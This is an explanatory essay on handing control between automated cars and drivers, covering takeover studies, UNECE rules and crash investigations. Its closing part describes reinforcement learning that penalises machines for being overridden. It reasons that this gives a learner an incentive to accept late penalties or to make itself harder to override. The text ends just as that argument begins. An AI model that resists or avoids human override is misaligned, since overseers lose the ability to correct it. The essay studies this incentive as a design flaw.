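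Evidence from real traffic also suggests that drivers first touch the controls partway through the takeover. *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (2023) reports on thirty people who each received four takeover requests on public roads, after five or six minutes of automated driving. In 38% of cases, they were already looking at the road ahead when the request came. In 72%, whether or not they had been looking ahead, they first looked at the instrument display, and only then put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator and switched off the automation. All thirty drivers had switched off the automation within 10 seconds, but this measures when they began driving manually rather than when their driving became safe.

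The time a driver needs before she can drive safely again must depend on the task. Holding a lane on an empty road requires much less understanding than merging in front of a lorry, so she may be ready for the first long before the second.

Average response times are a poor basis for design because a few people take far longer than the rest. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If those times follow a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve that often fits reaction times, one driver in a hundred would need more than 9.6 seconds. A car that allowed twice the average would hand over control to several in every hundred drivers before they responded.

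### What simulators can't show

In their meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that the realism of the simulator made no significant difference to takeover time. Only 5 of the studies used real cars, and the most realistic category groups them with 40 that used simulators on moving platforms, so the result is mostly a comparison of simulators with one another.

Liang and colleagues compared the 2.72-second average with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported from real cars, where the average was 1.14 seconds. The people in those cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the automation, so the shorter time doesn't mean that ordinary drivers respond faster on real roads.

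A simulator could make people look either better or worse than they are. Participants may hurry less than they would on a motorway because nobody can get hurt, but they may also be more alert because they know researchers invited them for a reason. In the fifth drive of the commuting study, participants in the group without announced limits went back to shorter glances before the failure happened. Nkusi and colleagues suspect that they expected something unusual on the last day. A commuter who has driven the car for years has no such warning on an ordinary day.

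Simulator studies are also too small to measure how often rare failures happen. To be 95% confident that fewer than one handover in 10,000 ended in a crash, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 handovers without a crash, which is more than six times the number of participants in the whole meta-analysis. Experiments are good at showing which conditions make people slower, but they can't estimate the small probabilities of the worst outcomes, which a cost comparison needs.

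### Readiness as a probability

Because the car can't observe readiness directly, it has to work with a probability $q$ that the driver is ready. Each signal changes $q$ according to how much more often ready drivers produce it than unready ones:

$$q_{\text{new}} = \frac{q\,P(\text{signal}\mid\text{ready})}{q\,P(\text{signal}\mid\text{ready}) + (1-q)\,P(\text{signal}\mid\text{unready})}$$

Suppose $q$, the probability that the driver is ready, starts at 0.6. The driver is looking at the road. Ready drivers do this 90% of the time and unready drivers 40%, so $q$ rises to 0.77. She also has a firm grip on the wheel, which is true of 80% of ready drivers and 50% of unready ones, so $q$ rises to 0.84. She then answers a question from the car correctly. If 95% of ready drivers and 20% of unready ones would do so, $q$ rises to 0.96.

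The calculation assumes each signal is independent evidence. If the car treated every second of looking at the road as a new signal, $q$ would climb from 0.6 to about 0.99 in five seconds. But a driver whose mind is wandering can look at the road for five seconds as easily as for one, so the last four seconds add very little evidence of attention.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models decisions made with only clues to the true state. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities as clues arrive, and chooses actions by their expected cost. An action can therefore be worth taking for what it reveals. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) says this matters in autonomous driving because a controller that only reacts may not anticipate a dangerous situation early enough.

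Earlier models of shared control often left out the hardest part of the problem, which is determining whether the operator is paying attention. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) gives the operator an attention level of 0 or 1 and lets the machine request her attention, but it assumes the machine always has the correct level to plan with.

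*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) models the handover as a POMDP. The car can drive itself only on some roads, so a long route may require the driver to take over. The state includes the driver's condition, the time remaining and the last message to her. The car has only imperfect sensors to detect her condition. At each moment it can send her another message or give up and pull over, and the plan balances the annoyance of repeated messages against the need to get her attention.

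Solving this small problem gives the chance that a handover will succeed in a given situation, and a second planner uses that chance to choose the route. If the driver is busy, a longer road that the car can manage alone may be better than a shorter one where she would have to take over in two minutes. Wray and colleagues tested the planner on real road data from ten cities, but the results still depend on how well the model of the driver matches actual people. The model also assumes that the car can always pull over safely, which isn't true in a tunnel or on a bridge without a hard shoulder.

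Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues estimated such a model from human responses in *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*. Their car keeps driving but prompts the person to identify an object when its software can't identify one confidently. It can also prompt when it doesn't need the answer, to check or restore the person's attention. In a ten-minute web game, 39 people had four seconds to answer each question, and they also did arithmetic for part of the game. The arithmetic slowed their answers by 364 milliseconds. Being asked an unnecessary question about the previous object, ten seconds earlier, sped them up by 154 milliseconds.

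Pant and colleagues used these data to simulate a person who is either attentive or inattentive, and then computed when the car should ask its extra questions. They gave each extra question a small penalty to represent the fatigue of answering.

| Rule for asking extra questions | Extra questions per real one | Real questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 92.8% |
| At random | 1.48 | 95.4% |
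| When she is probably inattentive | 2.90 | 95.9% |
| Planned with the model | 0.83 | 98.2% |

The planned questions gave the best results, and only the rule that never asked interrupted less. A car that checks on the driver whenever $q$ is low can interrupt her constantly and gain little, because the timing of a check also matters. However, after an extra question, the 39 real people answered faster but not significantly more accurately. The gain of 5.4 percentage points was measured on the simulated person, and Pant and colleagues hadn't yet tested the planned questions on real people.

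The same approach works outside cars. Roy and Chanel describe an experiment in which people supervised a team of drones while a POMDP used heart signals to estimate their mental workload.

### Handing over, alerting or stopping

The numbers that follow are an illustration, not measurements. A car is approaching the end of the road it can drive. A handover costs 1 if the driver is ready and 100 if she isn't, and a safe stop costs 10. The expected cost of handing over immediately is

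$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 100 = 100 - 99q.$$

An immediate handover has a lower expected cost than stopping, which costs 10, only if $q$, the probability that the driver is ready, exceeds 90/99, or about 0.91. At $q = 0.6$, the driver is more likely than not to be ready, but an immediate handover has an expected cost of 40.6, about four times that of stopping.

Now suppose that the car can alert her first, at a cost of 2. After the alert she is ready with probability 0.95, and she responds if and only if she is ready. The car hands over if she responds and stops if she doesn't:

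$$2 + 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 10 = 3.45$$

The alert lowers the cost by 6.55 compared with stopping, because it makes some drivers ready and lets the car detect which ones are. If it roused nobody and only revealed who was ready already, the cost would be $2 + 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 10 = 6.6$, which is 3.4 below the cost of stopping, 10. Slightly more than half of the reduction therefore comes from knowing which drivers are ready.

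We can extend the example to other values of $q$ by assuming that the alert rouses seven in eight unready drivers and doesn't affect ready ones. This assumption gives the same 0.95 at $q = 0.6$.

| $q$ before the alert | Hand over now | Stop now | Alert first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70.3 | 10 | 3.79 |
| 0.60 | 40.6 | 10 | 3.45 |
| 0.90 | 10.9 | 10 | 3.11 |
| 0.95 | 5.95 | 10 | 3.06 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 10 | 3.01 |

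The alert is the best choice until $q$ reaches about 0.98. Above that, the driver is so likely to be ready that checking isn't worthwhile. Without the alert, the car would hand over once $q$ reached 0.91.

All of this holds only if her response proves that she is ready. If the response is a touch on the wheel, a groggy driver may give it by reflex. The next table again starts from $q = 0.6$ and varies how well the alert works, how many drivers respond while still unready, and how bad it is to hand over to one of them.

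| Ready after the alert | Unready drivers who respond | Cost of handing over to an unready driver | Chance that a driver who responds is ready | Alert, then hand over if she responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 100 | 1.00 | 3.45 |
| 0.95 | all | 100 | 0.95 | 7.95 |
| 0.80 | none | 100 | 1.00 | 4.80 |
| 0.80 | half | 100 | 0.89 | 13.80 |
| 0.95 | half | 1,000 | 0.97 | 28.20 |

If the alert makes 95% of drivers ready, the plan works even when the response is uninformative, because 0.95 is above the 0.91 needed for a handover. With a weaker alert, the response has to be informative, and in the fourth row it isn't informative enough. A driver who responds is ready with probability 0.89, so the car should stop whether or not she responds, and might as well skip the alert. In the last row, a motorway crash makes a mistaken handover ten times as harmful, which raises the required probability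 from 0.91 to 0.99, far above what a touch on the wheel can establish.

Delay can also raise the cost of stopping. The example assigns a cost of 10 to a stop either before or after the alert, but a car that has waited several seconds for an answer may have to brake harder or stop in a worse place. If 80% of drivers are ready after the alert and only they respond, stopping at once is better when the late stop costs more than 36.

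The cost of stopping also affects drivers who never receive an alert. If the car can only stop in a live lane, at a cost of 50, an immediate handover at $q = 0.6$ has a lower expected cost than stopping, and the required probability that the driver is ready drops from 0.91 to about 0.51. A car that follows this calculation and has a bad fallback will therefore hand control to people who are barely more likely to be ready than not. A manufacturer could make such handovers safer just by improving how the car stops.

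A harder question would make the response more informative. Identifying an object on the road, as in the web game, requires the driver to look and think, while touching the wheel doesn't. In the fourth row of the table, if a tenth of the unready drivers passed such a test instead of half, the cost would fall from 13.8 to 6.6. But answering a question takes longer than touching the wheel, and it occupies the driver when she should be watching the traffic. The harder question is worth asking here as long as it adds less than 5.4 to the cost.

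## Takeover requests, escalating warnings and automatic stops

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping. When a driver responds to a takeover request by taking hold of the steering wheel, the car may release control only if it also confirms that she is attentive. Looking at the road, looking at the mirrors or turning her head towards the driving task counts as being attentive.

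### A handover step by step

Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves within a lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver can watch a film on the car's screen, but the car must keep checking that she is available. It must have detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control that only the driver can reach. If it detects fewer than two, it warns her, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. It also issues one if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt.

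These checks can show that she is awake, but not that she knows anything about the traffic. They can also be slow. If she gave both signs and then fell asleep, 45 seconds could pass before the takeover request.

For an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during a ten-second wait and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so the request has to come at least 524 metres before the exit. For an unexpected event, such as a patch of missing lane markings, the car makes the request as soon as it detects the problem.

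The film stops when the request begins. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it normally can't stop yet. Within four seconds it must escalate the warning and add a vibration or another signal she can feel. If she still hasn't responded, the car can begin the safe stop ten seconds after the request at the earliest, or at once if it has a severe failure. It turns on its hazard lights and heads for the safest stopping place it can reach, which may be its own lane if it can't change lanes by itself. She can still take over during the stop. Afterwards the car stays where it is until she moves it, and she can't use the automation again until she restarts the engine.

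If the driver presses the brake without holding the wheel, the automation stays on and starts a takeover request, so that the car isn't left moving with nobody steering. Once she has taken over, the car is not allowed to switch to another system that steers continuously, which removes one source of confusion about who is driving.

Ten seconds is long compared with the average takeover times in experiments, though it may be too short for someone who has just woken up. It is too long for a sudden obstacle. At 130 km/h, the regulation requires the car to detect other road users at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds. Stopping at 5 m/s² takes 130 of those metres, so the car has to start braking within about half a second and can't wait for the driver. UNECE therefore requires the car to make emergency manoeuvres itself, and uses takeover requests for problems that let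 the car keep driving for a while.

### Reminders for a driver who never stopped being responsible

Regulation 171 covers cars that the driver has to supervise, so a lapse of attention is already a failure on her part, even if the car is driving perfectly. Above 10 km/h, UNECE sets these limits:

| Time after she looks away | What the car must do, at the latest |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask her to look at the road |
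| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Tell her to take control without assistance |
| 18 s | Begin a safe stop |

At 130 km/h, the car travels 650 metres in those 18 seconds. The limits on taking her hands off the wheel are looser. In the regulation's original version, the car prompts her to hold the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if a camera confirms that she is watching the road. It must escalate the warning within ten more seconds and begin a safe stop within ten seconds of that.

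The driver also has to give better evidence of attention at each successive stage. To satisfy the request to look at the road, she has to look at a relevant area, which excludes the dashboard, for long enough. That can be as little as 200 milliseconds. To satisfy the final alert, she has to drive without assistance. Her mind could still be wandering, which UNECE concedes the monitoring systems can't directly detect.

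### Newer rules

The 2023 version of Regulation 157 is still the basis for approvals, although manufacturers and suppliers proposed another supplement in July 2026. Regulation 171 is changing faster. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises its first series of amendments, which allow systems to omit some requests to hold the wheel and to start manoeuvres themselves. BMW received German approval for a system of this kind in 2025. According to electrive's *BMW receives driver assistance system approval for new iX3* (2025), drivers can keep their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h but must stay alert.

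GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the UN forum has adopted a second series of amendments, which can't take effect before the end of 2026 because of a six-month notification period. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records objections from the January meeting. Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but thought that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car could bring assistance too close to full automation. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force replied that each series added new uses and wasn't meant to correct safety problems, which didn't address the question about evidence. The chair of the wider working group invited all delegations to send safety data.

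On 24 June 2026, the same forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation relies less on strict tests with pass marks than on monitoring after sale and the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The forum has also adopted a regulation on systems that warn drowsy drivers.

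Britain passed an Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but many of its provisions still need further regulations. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* describes a government call for evidence on questions including how far the person who may have to take over should be held responsible for driving offences.

Regulation 171 doesn't apply in the United States, Canada or China. The United States relies on voluntary guidelines from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). US regulators can still investigate a design after crashes and press for a recall, so much of the American evidence on reminders comes from crashes.

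### Reminders as a price on inattention

A reminder is a penalty that the designer sets for looking away. The danger of a glance grows with every second, but the full penalty comes all at once when the glance passes a time limit. With a five-second limit, a driver gets a reminder if she looks at her phone for 5.1 seconds but not if she looks for 4.9. If she only wants to avoid reminders, her best strategy is to look away for just under five seconds, look up briefly and go back to her phone.

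The table shows how much of a drive she could spend looking away without a reminder under three simple rules.

| What the monitor requires | Cheapest way to satisfy it | Time spent looking away |
|---|---|---|
| A nudge on the wheel when asked | Nudge without looking up | Up to 100% |
| A 0.2-second look at the road every 5 seconds | Look up briefly, then away again | 96% |
| At most 5 seconds away at once, and 10 in any 30 | Space the glances out | 33% |

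The second rule uses the minimum times in Regulation 171. UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with the trick of repeated short glances, for example by making the driver look at the road for longer before the timer resets, but lets them choose the method. The third rule comes from the commuting simulator that Nkusi and colleagues used, where people on average stayed well within the limit.

A designer could also make the limit unpredictable. UNECE sets five seconds as the latest time for a reminder, so the limit could be set at random for each glance, anywhere between two and five seconds. A three-second glance would then bring a reminder one time in three. Suppose a driver gains 1 point for each second she looks at her phone and loses 6 for a reminder. With a fixed limit of five seconds, her best glance lasts almost five seconds. With the random limit, each second after the first two gains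 her 1 point but loses her 2 on average, so her best glance lasts two seconds. The random limit doesn't help if she finds reminders only mildly annoying and loses fewer than 3 points for each. A driver who finds unpredictable reminders infuriating may also switch off the assistance or buy a different car.

A lock-out is a much heavier penalty, but few drivers ever incur one. Regulation 171 requires a car to refuse further assistance for the rest of the drive if prolonged inattention has triggered more than one safe stop. A driver who responds to every reminder with a glance never triggers the lock-out. The loss also depends on when the lock-out happens. If the assistance is worth 1 point a minute, a driver locked out ten minutes into a two-hour drive loses 110 points, while one locked out five minutes before the end loses 5. Under Regulation 157, a single safe stop triggers a lock-out, but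 the driver can get the automation back by restarting the engine, with the car already at a standstill.

Safety is also an argument against lock-outs, since they take lane keeping away from a driver who has just shown that she isn't paying attention. If she was distracted by her phone, having to steer will probably bring her eyes back to the road. If she is falling asleep, she may be worse off without the assistance, and the car should try to get her to stop.

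### What drivers learn from reminders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published a study in 2024 of how drivers adapt to attention warnings. Fourteen people drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. Over 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot steering, they set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

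Most drivers answered the reminders within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings, fewer than 2%, escalated further, and the number of escalations fell by 64% after the first week. That fall doesn't prove that the reminders kept drivers attentive, because drivers had learned that a nudge was enough. The cameras showed that, as people got used to the system, they looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often in the moments around the reminders.

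The study covered only 14 drivers and one make of car, so it doesn't show how common this is. It also tested a monitor that measured force on the wheel, which is easier to fool than a camera. But in the commuting simulator, which monitored gaze, some drivers still crashed when the automation failed silently. A camera can make people look up more often, but it can't ensure that they pay attention when they do.

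To find out whether drivers have learned to pay attention or only to avoid setting off the monitor, a manufacturer could cut the limit on off-road glances from five seconds to three in a random half of its cars. Drivers who only want to avoid setting it off would shorten their glances to just under three seconds and take more of them. Drivers who had learned to pay attention would already be watching the road more in heavy traffic and less in light traffic, whatever the limit. A better test would measure how quickly each group responds to a hazard that the car misses, but it would have to be run on a test track.

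### The price of false braking

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the history of her movement each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

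The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the car didn't warn her until the second was over. She had been looking at her phone, and video showed her eyes off the road for about a third of the drive. The car travelled about 18 metres during the delay. By a rough calculation, braking hard from the start of the delay would have at least halved the impact speed.

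A few invented numbers show what the delay assumed. Suppose the software raises 1,000 alarms, of which 990 are false. Each false braking costs 1 point, so the delay saves 990 points. In each of the 10 real emergencies, the delay costs 10,000 points unless the operator is already dealing with it, which she does with probability $q$. The delay is worthwhile only if

$$990 > 10 \times (1-q) \times 10{,}000,$$

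so $q$ has to be above 0.99. If she is looking away for a third of the time, the delay costs at least 33,000 points and saves 990. False braking does have a real cost, since other drivers may run into the back of the car. Uber's mistake was to leave out the cost of delay when the operator wasn't watching.

Other decisions made $q$ matter more or lowered it. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. In simulations Volvo ran later, that braking system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

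Ford made a similar trade-off in a car sold to the public. In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free motorway system, after two fatal crashes in which cars using it hit stationary vehicles at night. The agency reported that the cruise control was designed not to respond to stationary objects at 62 miles per hour or more, to reduce false braking. At those speeds, the driver is the main protection against hitting a stopped car in her lane, but the system is marketed as letting her relax. As at Uber, the design reduced false braking by relying on the driver's attention, while making her less likely to be attentive.

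In April 2024, NHTSA closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot and concluded that the system's weak checks on driver engagement didn't suit what it allowed people to do. In 59 of the crashes the agency examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. An attentive driver could have braked or steered, but most of these drivers did so too late or not at all. In another 111 crashes, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Better reminders would help with inattention, and preventing accidental switch-offs requires a better threshold for overrides.

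Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether that was enough, partly because owners had to opt in to some of the changes and could easily reverse them. The inattentive drivers the warnings were meant for will tend to disable them if they can.

In October 2025, NHTSA also opened an investigation into reports that Tesla's more ambitious Full Self-Driving system, which the driver still has to supervise, had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes. The agency is looking at whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. If the reports are right, the design does not allow for the time a driver needs to notice a manoeuvre, realise that it is wrong and stop it. Even an attentive driver can't prevent a turn through a red light if the car gives no sign of it before it starts to move.

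### Keeping the driver engaged or letting her go

All these reminders try to restore attention that the automation has removed. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) ask whether it would be better not to remove it. They based the paper on ten years of classroom debates. One of them argues for blending, in the form of haptic shared control, and another argues for traded control.

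The argument for blending is that a driver who never stops steering has nothing to take over. Her hands are on the wheel, she has to look where she is going, and if the motor pulls the wrong way she can feel it and resist. She also keeps practising. In a 1958 experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, people who returned to a tracking task after a break of a year or two did worse for the first 15 minutes than they had before the break, which is a long time for a driver who has just been asked to take over. Direct evidence that automation erodes skill is scarce, because it would take a long study with a group that agreed not to use the automation. In the simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, drivers also hit the fewest obstacles with blending.

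Critics of blending reply that the driver has to make a constant effort for little benefit. De Winter and a colleague argued in 2011 that shared control improves performance only slightly over driving by hand. Abbink and colleagues have answered that the aim is to keep people able to catch the machine's errors, not to improve performance. But blending doesn't guarantee that people will catch them, since drivers in the simulator seem to have waited for the motor to act even when the automation had missed an obstacle.

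The best argument for traded control comes from systems that don't require a bored supervisor. De Winter and colleagues count automatic emergency braking as traded control. The person drives nearly all the time, and the machine takes over for a second or two when she fails. She keeps her attention on the road because nobody else is driving. At the other extreme, a machine that can handle a road completely, and can stop safely, doesn't require her attention at all. Problems arise mostly when the car does almost all of the driving and she is responsible for the rest. De Winter and colleagues also point out that automation can sometimes improve a driver's awareness of the traffic, if she has a reason to use the spare capacity to watch the road.

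They end up agreeing that trading works better in simple environments and blending works better in moderately complex ones. The frequency of handovers may explain why. Suppose blending takes 0.1 points of effort a minute, or 6 points an hour, and each traded handover adds 3.45 points, as in the earlier example with a reliable alert. Trading then has the lower total on an empty motorway with one handover an hour, but blending has the lower total with two or more. Blending has a further advantage if the car makes mistakes it doesn't detect, since the car can't request a takeover for those.

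This calculation depends on the assumption that drivers who blend control with the car pay attention and drivers who trade control with it respond to alerts. De Winter and colleagues found only a few experiments that compared the two directly, which is a small basis for decisions about millions of cars. Regulators are moving away from blending on motorways. When a car no longer requires the driver to hold the wheel, she can't feel what the steering is doing, and the camera has to make up for that.

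## When being overridden counts against the machine

A reminder penalizes the driver for failing to watch the car. Engineers who train robots and cars by reinforcement learning often penalize the machine instead, deducting points each time a person has to override it. This is the reverse of the penalty that discourages a machine from overriding a person.

Someone watching a robot arm can more easily see that it is about to jam a peg than write a formula for inserting one well. If she takes over only when something is going wrong, each override marks a mistake, and subtracting a penalty from the machine's reward each time turns her judgement into a number it can learn from. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, argue that nobody needs to guide a machine that is driving well, so it should learn to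 avoid the situations in which people step in.

Penalising the machine for each override works best early in training. Suppose a person overrides 90% of the machine's mistakes and, by misjudgement, 2% of its sound actions. If 5% of its actions are mistakes, about 70% of her overrides correct real mistakes. Once training has cut mistakes to 0.1% of actions, only about 4% do. Nearly every penalty then falls on a sound action, and if the penalty is fixed, the machine mostly learns to avoid her false alarms.

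### Where the deduction falls

In Wu and colleagues' left-turn task, a machine works the pedals of a simulated car that has to turn left out of a side road while other cars refuse to give way. The machine earns 10 points for getting through and loses 10 for a collision. It also loses 10 when a person takes over, but there is no further penalty for the takeover while she drives, because the machine learns from those steps as examples of good driving.

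Wu and colleagues' algorithm applies the deduction to the first step under human control. It therefore scores the person's correction at −10 and penalizes the machine's earlier actions only indirectly, because they led to that step. The machine also learns to copy what the person did, which works against this side effect.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) deducts a point for the machine's last action before the person steps in. Every other step scores zero and there is no separate reward for the task, so the machine is trained only to avoid being overridden. The paper reports that this works better than plain imitation when the person's corrections are poor, because the training signal depends only on when the person stepped in, not on what the person did next.

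Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, also train a simulated car without a task reward. Their deduction applies at the first moment of an override and grows with the angle between the machine's action and the person's, from 0 if the two point the same way to 2 if they are opposite.

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, spread the deduction over the three steps before the override. They deduct 0.05 points for the last step, 0.03 for the one before it and 0.018 for the first. Only the first two overrides in an attempt count, so that deductions for many overrides don't outweigh the 10 points for success.

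In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) replace the person with an automatic safety rule. Before each action, the rule compares the action's risk with that of a cautious backup controller. If the action is too much riskier, the backup takes over, and the run ends at that point in the machine's training data, with a penalty.

| Method | Who overrides | What loses points | Deduction per override | Reward for success |
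|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Person | First step under human control | 10 | 10 |
| Li, Peng and Zhou | Person | First moment of the override | 0 to 2 | None |
| Luo, Dong and colleagues | Person | Last machine action before it | 1 | None |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues | Person | Last three machine actions before it | 0.098 in total | 10 |
| Wagener and colleagues | Safety rule | The action that the rule blocks | 2 or 0.1, depending on the task | Points for speed |

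Two of these methods pay 10 points for success, yet one deducts about a hundred times as much for an override as the other.

### How much the penalty helps

In the left-turn task, the method of Wu and colleagues matched the best average reward of the other methods in fewer than 50 practice runs. In a second task, steering through dense motorway traffic, it took 220 runs to match the distance the best of the other methods could drive without a collision. But two of the other methods used the same kind of penalty, so the penalty can't explain the lead over them. When Wu and colleagues tested the components separately, every one helped, and the most important was a rule for replaying the most useful human corrections more often.

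A model trained to imitate a human driver supplied the overrides in these comparisons. To represent an incompetent helper, Wu and colleagues replaced a third of the model's corrections with random actions, and the car learned about as well as before. But the overrides still came at the same moments. A penalty for being overridden depends on when the person steps in, so a fairer test of the penalty would have included overrides at the wrong times.

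Iavorskaia and colleagues used a real robot arm and human operators. The arm had to insert a peg, fit a vent lid one edge at a time, and route a cable around an obstacle before plugging it in. It started with a policy that imitated 20 human demonstrations. This policy stayed fixed while the arm learned corrections to add to it. HIL-SERL, the main method used for comparison, also learns from human overrides but retrains the whole policy. The table gives success rates in per cent.

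| Task | Imitation alone | HIL-SERL, 10 min | Res-HIL, 10 min | HIL-SERL, final | Res-HIL, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Peg, hard | 28 | 30 | 64 | 94 | 96 |
| Vent lid | 44 | 10 | 50 | 84 | 100 |
| Cable, two cameras | 46 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 88 |
| Cable, three cameras | 70 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 100 |

The final figures come after 20 minutes of training on the easy peg task and 45 minutes on the others. To see what the penalty contributed, Iavorskaia and colleagues removed it and retrained the arm on the easy peg task. The arm reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help, whereas the full method reached 100% in 8 minutes. Without the part that copies human corrections, the arm reached only 20%. So the penalty for being overridden sped up learning, but the operator's corrections mattered far more. They ran this comparison only on the easiest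 task.

The timing of the deduction could probably be better. The arm acts seven times a second, so the three penalised steps cover about 0.43 seconds. The operator needs some of that time to notice a problem and move her hand, so the mistake that prompted her may often have happened before those steps. The largest deduction falls on an action the arm took when she was already reaching for the controls.

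The results from 2021 to 2023 are out of date as a guide to what robots can do. Peng, Mo and colleagues, from the same group as Li, Peng and Zhou, published a method in 2023 that gives a positive value to the human's action and a negative one to the machine action it replaced. Iavorskaia and colleagues describe newer methods from 2025 and 2026 that use overrides to fine-tune large pretrained robot models, or treat each override as a sign that the person preferred a different course of action. Their own method uses the deduction as a small supplement to imitation, which seems sensible.

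### Why a larger penalty has its own cost

Wagener and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots. One earned points for racing around a circle but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. The other, a running robot called the half-cheetah, earned points for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. With their method, the half-cheetah broke its safety limit during training orders of magnitude less often than with standard methods.

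They then varied the penalty for the half-cheetah and measured how it ran with the safety rule switched off. Larger penalties made it safer and made it learn to be safe sooner, but lowered its return.

Any penalty above zero was enough when the safety rule planned 16 steps ahead, but the penalty had to be relatively large with a simpler rule that looked only one step ahead. In the main experiment with the simpler rule, the robot never broke its limit during training but was consistently unsafe after the rule was turned off.

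Wagener and colleagues explain this by the choices left to the robot. If a rule steps in very late, the robot may already be in a position where it would override every available action. A learner can then collect reward on the way into that position and accept the deduction at the end. Say that one route earns 1 point now and leads to an unavoidable override $T$ steps later, while the other earns nothing. The learner takes the first route if

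$$1 - \gamma^T \lambda > 0$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for being overridden and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight that a learner gives to a point one step later. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a penalty of 1.2 is enough to deter it when the override comes one step later. At 20 steps the penalty must exceed 8.2, and at 40 steps it must exceed 68. No fixed penalty is large enough for every task, and very large ones make learning unstable.

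### When people would override even the best driver

Wu and colleagues offer a proof that their penalty doesn't change which policy is best. The proof assumes that people always step in when the next state would be unacceptable, and that their judgement never varies. Wu and colleagues concede that these assumptions are hard to maintain in practice, because people get tired and differ from one another.

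The proof also has a gap. It relies on an established result that a change to the reward is harmless if it has the form

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is a fixed number attached to each state, $s$ is the present state and $s'$ the next. A scheme of this form deducts 10 points when the car enters an unacceptable state, but it also pays them back, adjusted for the discount, when the car leaves it. The penalty of Wu and colleagues has no refund. Each override leaves a permanent loss, and permanent losses can change which policy scores best.

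A weaker claim is true. If people would never override the best policy, then the penalty falls only on its rivals and it stays the best. Wagener and colleagues prove a more general version for their safety rule, with rewards of at most 1 point per step:

$$V^* - V \le \left(\lambda + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)P + \varepsilon$$

The left side is how much less the trained policy earns than the best one. $P$ is the probability that the rule would override the best policy, weighted towards the near future, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far training fell short of the best result on the penalised task. The fraction accounts for the later reward lost when an override ends the run. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a penalty of 2 and a $P$ of 0.05, the best policy can earn at most 0.6 points plus $\varepsilon$ more than the trained one, out of a possible 10.

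With human supervisors, $P$ is rarely zero. A passenger may brake because she feels sick, or take an exit the car doesn't know she wants. People would occasionally override even an excellent driver, so penalizing overrides gives the machine a reason to drive less well.

### The incentive to be harder to override

The departure can take the form of making overrides more difficult. The argument for this has four premises:

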